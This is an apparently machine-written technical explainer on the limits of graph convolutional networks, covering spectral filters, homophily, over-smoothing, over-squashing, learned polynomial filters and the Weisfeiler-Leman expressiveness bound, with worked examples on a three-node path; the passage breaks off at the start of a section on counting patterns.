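# The limits of graph convolutional networks and how structural attacks exploit them

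## What does a graph convolutional network compute?

A graph convolutional network (GCN) is a neural network for graphs, which consist of items (nodes) and the connections between them (edges). For each node, a layer takes a weighted average over the node and its direct neighbours, then passes the result through learned weights. After a few layers, the network outputs a class for every node or one class for the whole graph. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) introduced the model to classify documents in a citation network from a few labelled examples. The GCN became a default baseline, and related models are now used in chemistry, recommendation and fraud detection. Starting from the arithmetic of a single layer, researchers have since worked out which properties of a graph a GCN cannot represent and shown that a structural attack,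 a deliberate change to a few connections, can cause it to make errors.

### Graphs, and why a detector would use them

A graph with n nodes has an n × n adjacency matrix A, with a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. A node's degree is its number of neighbours. Each node also has features, a list of numbers such as the word counts of a document or the request rate of a browsing session. Each row of the feature matrix X holds one node's features.

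Node classification assigns a label to each node. In Cora, a citation network that Kipf and Welling used, the nodes are 2,708 documents and the 5,429 edges are citation links. The task is to assign each document to one of seven classes after training on 20 examples per class. Graph classification assigns one label to a whole graph. For example, it might predict a chemical property of a molecule, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges.

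Fraud and intrusion data fit this form well. Payments join accounts, a shared device links the accounts that used it, and network connections join computers. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) points out that a single account in a fraud ring can look ordinary, but the ring is dense where legitimate activity is sparse. In *Non-Intrusive Graph-Based Bot Detection for E-Commerce Using Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, Zhao, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested a graph network on about 80,000 real sessions from an online shop, together with bots, some of which they injected. They linked each session to the pages it visited. The graph network reached an AUC (the probability of ranking a random bot above a random human) of 0.97, compared with 0.91 for a network that used the session features alone. At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, it caught 90% of the bots, compared with 75%.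 The gain depended on the choice of edges. Before the researchers removed heavily connected nodes such as style sheets, the graph network's AUC was 0.88, lower than the AUC without a graph.

Evidence from payment data is mixed. In *A Systematic Evaluation Protocol of Graph-Derived Signals for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026), most kinds of graph information improved fraud detection over transaction features alone. Maganti (2026), in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, found the opposite on Elliptic, a standard set of labelled Bitcoin transactions. Trained without access to the test period, the best graph network scored an F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.69, while a random forest, which averages many decision trees over the features, scored 0.82. This is weaker evidence against using connections than it seems, because 71 of the 165 features are hand-built aggregates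 that already capture much of what one round of averaging over neighbours would.

### From spectral filters to the GCN layer

The word "convolution" comes from image recognition, where a small filter slides across a grid of pixels. A graph has no "left" or "up" along which to slide a filter, so the derivation of the GCN uses frequencies instead. We can follow the steps on a path of three nodes a, b and c, with edges a–b and b–c. The signal x = (1, 0, 0) puts the value 1 on node a and 0 on the others.

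**The normalised Laplacian.** Divide each edge by the square root of the product of its two end nodes' degrees and call the resulting matrix N. In symbols, N = D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), where D is the diagonal matrix of degrees. On the path the degrees are 1, 2 and 1, so both edges get the weight 1/√2, about 0.71. The normalised Laplacian is

L = I − N,

where I is the identity matrix. It measures disagreement between neighbours. Its eigenvectors are patterns of values over the nodes, and the eigenvalue λ of each pattern, always between 0 and 2, gives the pattern's frequency: how sharply it varies from neighbour to neighbour. The path has eigenvalues 0, 1 and 2. The pattern for 0 is (1, √2, 1), with one sign throughout; for 1 it is (1, 0, −1), one end against the other; for 2 it is (1, −√2, 1), which flips at every edge.

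**A spectral filter.** Any signal is a mixture of these patterns. A filter multiplies the share of each pattern by a number g(λ) and adds the results up again:

y = U g(Λ) Uᵀ x,

where the columns of U are the eigenvectors and Λ holds the eigenvalues. A filter that keeps low eigenvalues and suppresses high ones smooths the signal. If every g(λ) is a free parameter, the filter is as flexible as possible, but it has n parameters and can draw on any part of the graph. Multiplying by U also takes on the order of n² operations, after the even costlier job of finding the eigenvectors. For Pubmed, a citation network with 19,717 documents, n² is about 389 million, although the graph has only 44,338 edges.

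**The Chebyshev polynomial of order K.** Defferrard, Bresson and Vandergheynst (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Graphs with Fast Localized Spectral Filtering*, removed both obstacles by restricting g to a polynomial. In the notation that Kipf and Welling later used,

y = θ₀T₀(L̃)x + θ₁T₁(L̃)x + … + θ_K T_K(L̃)x.

Here L̃ = 2L/λmax − I is the Laplacian rescaled so that its eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1, λmax is the largest eigenvalue of L, and the θs are learned. The Chebyshev polynomials are defined by T₀(z) = 1, T₁(z) = z, and, for each later one, T_k(z) = 2z·T_{k−1}(z) − T_{k−2}(z). The formula no longer contains the eigenvectors. Each further term requires one more multiplication by a matrix that is almost entirely zeros, so the amount of computation grows with K times the number of edges. The filter has K + 1 parameters however large the graph is. Its output at each node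 depends only on nodes at most K steps away, since the k-th power of L links only nodes at most k steps apart.

On the path, λmax is 2 and L̃ is −N. The three terms for x = (1, 0, 0) are (1, 0, 0), (0, −0.71, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A single layer with K = 2 therefore reaches the far node c, and θ₂ alone determines how strongly. The construction also performs almost as well as ordinary convolution on images of handwritten digits. With the pixels as nodes, Defferrard and colleagues reported 99.14% accuracy, against 99.33% for a conventional image network.

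**The cut to K = 1.** Kipf and Welling kept only the first two terms and set λmax to 2, on the reasoning that training would adapt the weights to the change of scale. The filter becomes

y = θ₀x − θ₁Nx.

The filter is now first-order, meaning linear in the Laplacian, and one layer reaches one step. Each layer needs only one sparse multiplication, so the same amount of computation allows more layers, and k layers still reach k steps. Kipf and Welling also expected less overfitting to local neighbourhoods in graphs where some nodes have far more neighbours than others. The drawback, according to *Return of ChebNet* (Hariri, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), is a strong bias towards local information.

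**One coefficient instead of two.** Setting θ = θ₀ = −θ₁ gives

y = θ(I + N)x.

This halves the parameters and saves further multiplications, but it fixes the balance between a node and its neighbours in advance, an assumption that Kipf and Welling list among the model's limitations. It also creates a numerical problem because the matrix I + N multiplies a pattern with eigenvalue λ by 2 − λ. Each layer therefore doubles the smoothest pattern, and ten layers multiply it by 1,024 unless the learned weights compensate.

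**Added self-connections.** The last step, the "renormalisation trick", adds an edge from every node to itself before normalising, where the previous formula added I afterwards. With D̃ for the degrees after this addition, the new matrix is

S = D̃^(−1/2) (A + I) D̃^(−1/2).

Its largest eigenvalue is 1, so the smoothest pattern keeps its size through any number of layers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks* that self-connections always lower the largest eigenvalue of the corresponding Laplacian. It falls from 2 to about 1.5 on Cora, and from 2 to 7/6 on the three-node path. This is a further benefit because averaging with N alone multiplies a pattern at eigenvalue 2 by −1 in every layer, so the pattern keeps flipping sign and never fades. At 1.5 the factor is −0.5, so the pattern fades quickly.

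With many features per node, a weight matrix W takes the place of θ, and a nonlinear function σ, usually one that replaces negative numbers with 0, follows. The complete layer is

H_new = σ(S H W),

where H holds the current values of all nodes, starting with H = X. Kipf and Welling normally used two such layers.

They also compared the steps of the derivation on three citation networks. The table gives their mean accuracy in percent over 100 runs.

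| Filter in each layer | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev, K = 3 | 69.8 | 79.5 | 74.4 |
| Chebyshev, K = 2 | 69.6 | 81.2 | 73.8 |
| First-order, two coefficients | 68.3 | 80.0 | 77.5 |
| First-order, one coefficient | 69.3 | 79.2 | 77.4 |
| With added self-connections (the GCN) | 70.3 | 81.5 | 79.0 |
| No graph at all | 46.5 | 55.1 | 71.4 |

The GCN is best in every column, but on Citeseer and Cora its lead over the best alternative is half a point or less. The large gap is between methods that use the citation links and methods that ignore them. These results support the claim that the filter that needs less computation loses no accuracy on this kind of task, where a document's label can mostly be inferred from its neighbors.

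### The path, one layer at a time

Multiplying by S divides node i's own value by dᵢ + 1, where dᵢ is its degree, and adds the value of each neighbour j divided by √((dᵢ + 1)(dⱼ + 1)). On the path, a and c each weight their own value by 1/2, b weights its own by 1/3, and each edge has weight 1/√6, about 0.41.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After one layer | 1/2 | 0.41 | 0 |
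| After two layers | 5/12 | 0.34 | 1/6 |

These figures leave out the learned weights and the nonlinearity. After one layer, node c still holds 0 whatever the weights are, because the weights only multiply values that have already reached a node. After two layers, c holds 1/√6 × 1/√6 = 1/6, the product of the two edge weights on the only two-step route from a. Node a holds 5/12, the sum of 1/4 from staying at a for both steps and 1/6 from going to b and back.

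Leaving out the nonlinearity distorts less than one might expect, since Wu and colleagues removed it from between the layers of real GCNs and found comparable accuracy on many tasks. The word "average" is slightly loose, because the weights in an average add up to 1, while those flowing into b add up to 1.15 and those into a to 0.91.

Li, Han and Wu (2018), in *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*, identified this operation as a form of Laplacian smoothing, which moves each value towards those around it. They considered it the main reason GCNs work. Nodes in the same cluster share many edges, so smoothing makes their features similar and the nodes easier to classify. On Cora, one round of smoothing raised the accuracy of a one-layer network from 53% to 71%. A two-layer network reached 56% without the graph and 80% with it.

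### Message passing

The GCN belongs to a wider family that Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, named message-passing networks after noticing that at least eight published models shared one scheme. In each round, every node v computes a message from each neighbour w, adds the messages up, and updates its own state h:

m_v = Σ M(h_v, h_w, e_vw), then h_v(new) = U(h_v, m_v).

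M and U are functions with learned parameters, e_vw holds any features of the edge, and the sum runs over the neighbours of v. To classify a whole graph, a readout function combines the final states of all nodes in a way that does not depend on how the nodes are numbered.

In a GCN, the message is the neighbour's state times a fixed number that depends on the degrees of the two nodes. The update multiplies the sum of the messages by a weight matrix and applies a nonlinearity. Other message-passing networks let the features influence how much each neighbour counts, or treat a node's own state separately from its neighbours' states. All of them combine messages from direct neighbours by taking a sum, mean or maximum.

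### Homophily

Averaging over neighbours helps when neighbours resemble each other. Homophily is the tendency of connected nodes to share a label, and heterophily is their tendency to differ. A common measure of homophily is the fraction of edges whose two ends have the same label. Kipf and Welling wanted to move away from older methods that explicitly assumed homophily, since an edge need not mean similarity. But averaging brings the assumption back, because standard propagation relies on homophily implicitly and degrades without it, according to *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, 2026).

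The simple fraction can mislead, especially in detection, where one class is rare. If 5% of accounts are bots and edges form entirely at random, about 90% of edges still join accounts with the same label, nearly all of them human to human. Navuluru and colleagues recommend a measure that corrects for class balance, and they warn that one graph often contains both homophilic and heterophilic neighbourhoods. In the Bitcoin data, Maganti reports that fraudulent transactions are surrounded by legitimate ones, so averaging pulls their representations towards the legitimate class. In one test, shuffling the edges at random raised a graph network's F1 from 0.29 to 0.38. This is weak evidence about well-trained detectors, because the network scored far below the 0.69 in the main comparison, but the improvement is consistent with averaging over legitimate neighbours making fraud harder to detect.

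### Two meanings of "high-order structure"

GCNs are often criticized for missing "high-order structure". Besta, Scheidl and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 100 schemes in *Demystifying Higher-Order Graph Neural Networks* and found that the term is used for many different things, two of which matter for the GCN.

Multi-hop structure is information that lies two or more steps from a node, such as the value on node a when computing the output at node c. A one-layer GCN misses this information because it combines values only from a node and its immediate neighbors. A second layer, or a Chebyshev filter with K = 2, brings in information from two steps away, but how much of it is preserved remains an open question.

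A multi-node pattern is an arrangement of three or more nodes, such as a triangle or a four-cycle. A GCN can miss such a pattern even when all its nodes are one step apart, as in a triangle, because it sums the neighbours' values without recording whether those neighbours are connected to each other. Besta and colleagues give a pair of graphs, one with two triangles and one with none, in which every node has the same features and the same kinds of neighbours as its counterpart in the other graph. A GCN computes identical values for both graphs, and further layers leave them identical because each layer sums over neighbourhoods that still match.

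## What does a first-order graph convolution lose, and can more layers restore it?

A second GCN layer brings in values from two steps away, but only after averaging them twice. What this loses is easiest to see in terms of frequency, because averaging multiplies each pattern of values over the graph by a fixed number.

### The frequency response of stacked layers

Each eigenvector of S, the normalised adjacency matrix with added self-connections, is a pattern of values across the nodes. The smoothest pattern has eigenvalue m = 1, and the patterns that vary most sharply between neighbours have the lowest values of m. Without its nonlinearity, a GCN layer multiplies each pattern by its m, so k layers multiply it by m^k. On the path a–b–c, the eigenvalues are 1, 1/2 and −1/6, so two layers keep all of the smoothest pattern, a quarter of the second and 1/36 of the third.

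Training cannot change this shape. The weight matrices of k linear layers combine into a single matrix W*, and the output is S^k X W*. W* mixes the feature columns, but every column has passed through the same filter m^k. *Towards Understanding Graph Neural Networks* (2022) writes this filter as a polynomial in the Laplacian with fixed binomial coefficients. For two layers it is 1 − 2λ + λ², with λ = 1 − m. A Chebyshev filter with K = 2 can learn three coefficients separately, while the two-layer stack can only scale the whole polynomial.

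Suppose a task depends on how a node's immediate surroundings differ from its wider surroundings. The natural measure of this difference is the one-hop average minus the two-hop average, Sx − S²x, which multiplies each pattern by m − m².

| m | One layer: m | Two layers: m² | Ten layers: m¹⁰ | Two-hop difference: m − m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
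| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.001 | −0.75 |

The bottom row is close to the lowest value of m on Cora. In the top row, every stack of layers has the value 1 and the two-hop difference has the value 0. Scaling m^k to 0 there means multiplying it by 0, which removes all the other patterns too. The two-hop difference is also strongest at the sharply varying patterns, which a deep stack suppresses. *Simplified Graph Convolution with Heterophily* (2022) describes such a stack as a low-pass filter because it weakens high frequencies more than low ones.

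### The two-hop difference

*MixHop* (Abu-El-Haija, Perozzi and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the use of such a difference with an American who has a popular German friend. Most of the American's friends speak English, but many friends of friends speak German. Suppose German speakers have the value 1 and English speakers 0, and ignore the degree weights. If the American's one-hop average is 0.1 and two-hop average is 0.5, the difference is −0.4. Someone in an evenly mixed circle has an average of 0.5 at both distances, so the difference is 0. Two GCN layers give both people 0.5. One layer distinguishes them, but it gives the American the same value as someone for whom 10% of friends and 10% of friends of friends speak German. Only the difference distinguishes the American, who is on the boundary between social groups, from both of the others.

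Abu-El-Haija and colleagues proved that a GCN cannot represent this comparison. By their definition, a network represents the two-hop difference if, for some setting of its weights, its output equals

f(σ(SX) − σ(S²X))

for every graph, every feature matrix X and every activation function σ. The function f may be anything that never gives two different inputs the same output, so that the difference is always recoverable.

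The proof is by contradiction, so we assume that a GCN can do this. Since the definition covers every σ and every X, we can omit the nonlinearity and give each node its own feature, so that X = I. The output of k layers is then S^k W*.

1. In a graph without edges, S is the identity matrix. The difference S − S² is 0 and the output is W*, so W* = f(0).
2. Add one edge, between nodes 1 and 2. S now replaces the values of both nodes with their mean. A second averaging changes nothing, so S − S² is still 0 and the output is still f(0), which is W*. This is possible only if rows 1 and 2 of W* are equal.
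3. The same argument works for any pair of nodes, so all rows of W* are equal.
4. In a ring of four or more nodes, every node takes a plain average over itself and its two neighbours. Averaging equal rows leaves them unchanged, and the output is W* once more. But S − S² is no longer 0, because S² links nodes two steps apart and S does not. Hence f gives two different inputs the same output, which contradicts its definition.

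The published proof's last step is a looser argument that equal rows limit the output to rank one. The ring shows the contradiction explicitly.

The theorem shows that no single setting of the weights works on every graph, but a GCN may still do well on a particular graph. On the three-node path, again with X = I, a single linear layer with the weight matrix W = I − S outputs S(I − S) = S − S². Those weights contain the path's own edges, so they fail when the graph changes. An exact fit like this is also generally impossible when there are fewer features than nodes, as on Cora. The theorem does not estimate how good an approximation could be. It therefore matters more for a model that has to work on new graphs, such as unseen molecules, than for one that labels the remaining nodes of a single fixed network.

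### Does stacking recover the lost filters?

Kipf and Welling expected depth to make up for the cut to K = 1. They wrote that stacking first-order layers would still "recover a rich class of convolutional filter functions". They were describing the filter with two coefficients, one for the node itself and one for its neighbours, before they merged the two.

We can test the claim by factoring polynomials. A layer with separate coefficients multiplies each pattern by a + bm, where m is now an eigenvalue of whichever averaging matrix the layer uses. Stacked layers multiply these factors. Since m − m² = m(1 − m), two layers are enough to compute the two-hop difference. The first takes the average, and the second subtracts the average of that result from the result itself. So Kipf and Welling were right about the two-coefficient filter. The GCN loses the two-hop difference later, when it merges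 the coefficients.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) showed in *SoGCN* that stacked first-order layers cannot produce some filters, even with two coefficients per layer. A product of factors a + bm is zero only at real values of m, so it can never equal 1 + m², which adds the two-hop average to a node's own value and skips the one-hop average. Most high-degree filters have the same problem. A random polynomial of degree 100 has about three real roots on average, but a stack of first-order layers needs all 100 to be real. Second-order layers, with a factor a + bm + cm², can produce any polynomial filter, because every polynomial with real coefficients splits into linear and quadratic factors. If a graph has Γ distinct eigenvalues, (Γ − 1)/2 second-order layers, rounded up, can produce any filter on it. The three-node path needs one layer. Cora, with 2,708 nodes, could need more than a thousand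 for an exact match, though a useful approximation may take far fewer.

This analysis tracks one number per node, but real networks hold many. With two columns, a first-order layer that has separate weights can keep x in one column and its one-hop average in the other. The next layer can then form any combination of x, the one-hop average and the two-hop average, including 1 + m². The extra width removes the restriction to real roots, at least without the nonlinearity. It doesn't help the GCN, which averages every column in every layer and so cannot carry a value forward unchanged.

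Whether the lost filters matter depends on the task. Kipf and Welling found that neither separate coefficients nor Chebyshev filters of order 2 or 3 improved on the GCN on citation networks. In graphs like these citation networks, the smooth patterns already carry most of the information about the labels. Wu and colleagues removed the nonlinearities between layers, so that k layers amount to the fixed filter S^k, and concluded that most of the GCN's power probably comes from repeated averaging. On other benchmarks, including molecules, Wang and colleagues report that second-order layers consistently outperform a GCN baseline.

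### Over-smoothing

Extra layers also have a cost of their own. Over-smoothing is the tendency of repeated averaging to make all nodes alike, and it follows directly from the response m^k. In a connected graph every value of m except the first lies strictly between −1 and 1, so every pattern but the smoothest fades away. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Deep Graph Convolutional Networks*, derived the limit in closed form. They did so for layers that average S with the identity matrix, but S alone has the same limit. As the number of layers grows, the value at node i approaches

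√(dᵢ + 1) × [Σⱼ √(dⱼ + 1) xⱼ] / (2E + n),

where dᵢ is the degree of node i, E is the number of edges, n is the number of nodes, and the sum runs over all nodes j. The fraction is the same for every node. All that distinguishes one node from another in the limit is its degree.

If the signal on the path starts as (1, 0, 0), the values approach 2/7 at a, 0.35 at b and 2/7 at c as layers are added. The gap between a and c halves with every layer. It is 1/2 after one layer, 1/4 after two and about 0.001 after ten, when it is almost impossible to tell at which end the signal started.

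Li and colleagues, who first described the problem, demonstrated it on the social network of a 34-member karate club that had split into two factions. They passed the network through untrained GCNs with one to five layers. Two layers separated the factions fairly well, but with three or more, the factions mixed. They noted that mixing is especially quick in a graph this small with many links between its two groups.

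However, learned weights can enlarge what averaging shrinks. *The Oversmoothing Fallacy* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) restates an earlier bound by Oono and Suzuki on the distance between the nodes' values and the limiting pattern. Each layer multiplies the bound by sλ, where s is the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch a vector and λ, in this bound, is the second-largest eigenvalue of S. The bound therefore guarantees collapse if sλ is below 1, but not if it is above 1.

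Trained GCNs get worse with depth. Kipf and Welling obtained their best results with two or three layers and found that training could become difficult beyond seven. For years researchers mostly blamed over-smoothing, but Park and colleagues dispute this explanation. They took 128-layer networks on Cora and on Chameleon, a heterophilic graph, and removed the steps of a layer one at a time. When they removed averaging, which left an ordinary neural network, the nodes became alike about as fast as in the full GCN. Averaging alone had a much weaker effect. In the full network, they observed all values collapsing to zero, a familiar problem in deep networks that leaves almost no error signal for training. They also point out that popular software libraries initialize GCNs with weights poorly suited to the usual nonlinearity.

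One remedy combines skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, with batch normalisation, which rescales each feature to a standard spread. Both are standard elsewhere in deep learning. With both, GCNs kept a stable accuracy at up to 1,024 layers on most of the eight datasets tested, though memory limits meant fewer layers on the largest graphs. This is good evidence that a graph network can be deep without losing accuracy, but weaker evidence about the GCN itself, because skip connections restore the separate path for a node's own value that the GCN lacks. Many of the datasets still gave their best results with few layers, though Squirrel, Chameleon and a large citation network did better with more.

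Park and colleagues also gave every node identical features and found that trained GCNs still reached at least 91.3% of their normal accuracy on five datasets. They infer that GCNs can escape from over-smoothing, but the result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a GCN approaches identical features only in graphs where all degrees are equal. In the limit, a node's values are proportional to √(d + 1), where d is its degree, and averaging leaves that pattern unchanged. If the layers have no bias terms, no later layer can separate two nodes of equal degree.

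Part of the disagreement is about measurement. A common measure, the Dirichlet energy, adds up the squared differences between neighbours, so it falls whenever all values shrink. In *Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025) doubled the weights of a GCN on Cora, and the energy grew explosively instead of collapsing. Doubling the weights changes only the scale, so the classes are as easy to separate as before. When they divided the energy by the overall size of the values, the GCN's curve was nearly flat. They add that some collapse is useful, because classification becomes easier if the nodes of each class gather at their own point.

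*Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?* (2025) agrees that energy is a poor measure but reaches a different conclusion. It recommends the effective rank of the feature matrix, roughly the number of independent directions in which nodes differ. Rank does not depend on scale, so shrinking values cannot explain a fall in it. In the paper's experiments, rank fell along with accuracy in networks with as few as ten layers, even where energy did not change. This supports a real loss of information, but the correlation does not show whether averaging or poor training caused it. *Backward Oversmoothing* (2025) suggests that averaging contributes to poor training. Error signals also become smooth as they travel back through the layers, and the paper argues that this leads deep networks to settle early in poor solutions. If so, averaging does cause the loss, mainly through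 its effect on training.

### Over-squashing

A network can keep its nodes distinct and still fail to pass on a particular value from a distant node. Alon and Yahav (2020), in *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications*, named this problem over-squashing. The number of nodes within reach can grow exponentially with distance, but their information must fit into node states of fixed size. In their test problem, each leaf of a binary tree has an identifier and a label, and the network must report the label of the leaf whose identifier matches the one at a target node beyond the root. At depth 8, the root must pass on information about 256 leaves. Common graph networks could not fit even the training data on such problems, so overfitting was not the cause. GCNs suffered more than networks that learn how much weight to give each neighbour, because a GCN absorbs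 all incoming edges in the same way.

Topping, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding over-squashing and bottlenecks on graphs via curvature*, made the idea precise by asking how much the output at node i changes after a small change to the input x at node s. If the nodes are r steps apart and the network has r layers, then

|∂hᵢ/∂xₛ| ≤ (αβ)^r × (S^r)ᵢₛ.

Here α and β bound the gradients of the network's update and message functions. The last factor, the entry of S^r for the two nodes, depends only on the graph. In a binary tree, it falls exponentially with r.

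On the three-node path, the factor for a and c is 1/6, the same as the value at c after two layers. If the middle node gains 98 more neighbours, for a total of 100, a and c are still two steps apart, but the factor drops to 1/202. Topping and colleagues traced the worst cases to edges that act as bridges, with few triangles or four-cycles around them to provide alternative routes. They proposed rewiring, which adds edges around such bridges and may remove others.

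In *On Over-Squashing in Message Passing Neural Networks*, Di Giovanni, Giusti and colleagues (2023) extended the bound to networks with p numbers per node. The part that depends on the model becomes (cwp)^k for k layers, where c is the steepest slope of the nonlinearity and w is the largest single weight. More width therefore raises the limit, and in their experiments on ring-shaped and similar graphs, wider GCNs carried a label over longer distances. But width also makes the network more sensitive to every pair of nodes, which raises the risk of overfitting. Adding layers beyond the distance between the nodes does not generally help, because gradients vanish. Since the bound is only an upper limit on influence, a large value does not prove that a distant node has much influence.

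*Graph Rewiring in GNNs to Mitigate Over-Squashing and Over-Smoothing* (2026) still defines over-squashing as influence that decays rapidly with distance, and adds that having only a few paths between two regions makes it worse. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025) question whether this is one phenomenon. They separate computational bottlenecks, where too many messages arrive at one node, from topological bottlenecks, where few edges connect two parts of the graph. A grid has no topological bottleneck, yet influence between its opposite corners still fades. A node with very many neighbours is a computational bottleneck after a single layer. The distinction matters in practice because adding edges can widen a topological bottleneck while increasing the number of messages each node must combine.

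*Short-Range Oversquashing* (Mishayev, Amir and colleagues, 2025) presents a problem that isolates the effect of too many messages. A central node connects n sources to n targets, and each target must recover the label of the source with the same identifier. Every source is two steps from its target, so two layers are enough in principle, but the central node must store the whole assignment of labels. The paper proves that this node's states must together contain at least (n/2b) log₂(n/2) numbers of b bits each. Adding more central nodes improves the connections but not the result, because all central nodes compute identical states. In experiments, GCN accuracy fell as n grew, while a Transformer, in which every node can draw directly on every other, solved every case.

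The theorem does not fully explain these failures. For n = 200 and 32-bit numbers, the minimum is only about 21 numbers per node, and the tested networks had 256 or 1,024. Mishayev and colleagues acknowledge that size is not the only difficulty and suspect that networks struggle to encode a large, unordered collection without distorting it. A network with learned neighbour weights did reach 90% accuracy at n = 200, but its training was slow and delicate. Mishayev and colleagues also proved that a popular long-range test, in which a label must travel around a ring, needs many layers but only a small, constant number of values per node. The difficulty of that test therefore lies in training deep networks, not in compression. Poor results over long distances alone do not show that a node had too little capacity.

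### Mixing powers and learning the filter

If the GCN's main loss is that it fixes the filter in advance, the direct remedy is to let training choose it. Abu-El-Haija and colleagues did this by keeping several distances apart within each layer. A MixHop layer with the powers 0, 1 and 2 computes

H_new = [ σ(H W₀) | σ(S H W₁) | σ(S² H W₂) ],

where the bars mean that the three results stand side by side in separate columns. The first layer stores the one-hop and two-hop averages, and the second subtracts one from the other. This gives exactly the two-hop difference, with the same weights on every graph.

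As with a Chebyshev filter, computation grows with the highest power, so a layer that reaches K steps takes about K times as many multiplications as a GCN layer. Abu-El-Haija and colleagues regard this as no real increase because K is small. Choosing the powers and how many columns to give each is a larger burden. They trained a wide network with a penalty that pushes unneeded columns towards zero, removed those columns, and trained again. The best division of columns varied between datasets.

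Polynomial spectral networks make the filter itself the thing to be learned:

Y = α₀Z + α₁SZ + α₂S²Z + … + α_K S^K Z.

Z is a transformed version of the node features, and the response to each pattern is α₀ + α₁m + … + α_K m^K. Setting α₁ = 1, α₂ = −1 and the rest to 0 gives m − m². Negative coefficients also allow filters that favour sharp differences between neighbours, which suits heterophilic graphs. *Coefficient Decomposition for Spectral Graph Convolution* (2024) compares several designs. GPR-GNN first passes the features through a small neural network, usually a two-layer one, and then learns one α per power. JacobiConv, which *How Powerful are Spectral Graph Neural Networks* (2022) introduced, has no nonlinearity and learns separate coefficients for each output column. It replaces the plain powers with Jacobi polynomials to make training easier. The choice of family does not change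 which filters are possible. As Yan, Cai and colleagues (2026) note in *Convex-Concave Quadratic Spectral Filtering for Graph Neural Networks*, Chebyshev and Jacobi polynomials of order 2 produce the same set of filters.

Chen and colleagues reached a similar flexibility through depth. Their network, GCNII, uses the layer

H_new = σ( [(1 − α)SH + αH₀] [(1 − β)I + βW] ).

The first bracket mixes a share α of the initial values H₀, typically 0.1 or 0.2, back in after every averaging step. Values added at different layers are then averaged different numbers of times, so the output contains many powers of S, not only the highest. The second bracket keeps the weight matrix close to the identity, which limits how much information deep networks lose. Chen and colleagues proved that K such layers can express a polynomial filter of order K with arbitrary coefficients, and they report that accuracy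 improved steadily with depth. Earlier networks with only ordinary skip connections still did worse than two-layer ones.

High-order filters are harder to fit. If the response a task needs is already known, finding the coefficients requires solving a system of equations. *Generalized Learning of Coefficients in Spectral Graph Convolutional Networks* (2024) describes these systems as ill-conditioned, meaning that tiny errors in the input cause large errors in the solution. Wang and colleagues argue that when the coefficients are learned in training, most of them often need to be zero, which is difficult to learn without extra penalties. Both problems are reasons to prefer low orders. Yan and colleagues limited their filters to order 2 and gave each node its own mixture of low-, middle- and high-frequency responses. On ten datasets, their network tied for the best average rank on heterophilic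 graphs and came second on homophilic ones, against competitors that included high-order filters. One additional power of S and free coefficients therefore seem enough to recover much of what the GCN gives up.

Influence over long distances is harder to restore. Di Giovanni and colleagues point out that powers of the adjacency matrix are what make the sensitivity bound small, so a filter built from them has the same problem. In the example with 100 neighbours, a coefficient of 202 on S² would bring the value from a to c at full strength, but it would amplify every other two-step contribution in the graph by the same factor. Rewiring the graph can target the pair of nodes that needs to exchange information, but the added edges require more computation and can mix local and distant information that should stay separate for the task.

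## Which patterns of connection can these networks not recognise or count?

Learned filters and higher powers of S change how strongly each node's value affects other nodes, but they do not let a network detect whether two neighbours of a node are connected to each other. No message-passing network can detect this, however deep or wide. The proof uses a procedure for comparing graphs that Weisfeiler and Leman published in 1968.

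### The 1-WL test

Two graphs are isomorphic if they are the same apart from the numbering of their nodes. The one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman (1-WL) test looks for evidence that two graphs are not isomorphic.

1. Give every node a colour that stands for its features, so that nodes with identical features have the same colour.
2. For each node, note its own colour and the colours of its neighbours, with repeats but in no particular order.
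3. Assign a new colour to each distinct combination. Two nodes get the same new colour only if their own colours and their neighbours' colours all match.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the number of colours stops growing, which takes at most as many rounds as there are nodes.
5. Compare how many nodes of each colour the two graphs have. If the numbers differ, the graphs are not isomorphic. If they agree, the result is inconclusive.

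On the path a–b–c, where all nodes have identical features, the first round separates b, which has two neighbours, from a and c, which have one each. The second round separates no more nodes, so the procedure stops.

The test cannot distinguish two separate triangles from a single ring of six nodes, again with identical features, although only the first graph is in two pieces and contains triangles. In both graphs, every node has two neighbours of its own colour. The first round therefore gives every node the same new colour, and the test stops with six nodes of that colour in each graph.

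*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) proved that no message-passing network can separate two graphs that the 1-WL test cannot tell apart. The proof goes layer by layer. Suppose that nodes to which the test gives the same colour have had the same state so far. If two nodes still have the same colour after the next round, their neighbours' colours match one to one, and so do their neighbours' states. The two nodes therefore receive the same messages, and the update function gives them the same new state. After the last layer, both graphs have the same collection of states, so the readout function gives the same output for both. The argument holds for any weights and any number of layers.

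Wałęga and Cuenca Grau (2026), in *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, express the limit in terms of trees. A network with L layers gives the same output for a node in a graph as for the root of that node's "unravelling", the tree of all walks of up to L steps from the node. A walk can continue in two ways at every step on both the triangle and the six-node ring, so both unravel into the same tree, with eight walks of three steps. Two of these walks end where they began in the triangle, and none do on the ring. The tree does not show this difference, because a return to the start appears in it as a new node.

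### Counting copies of a pattern

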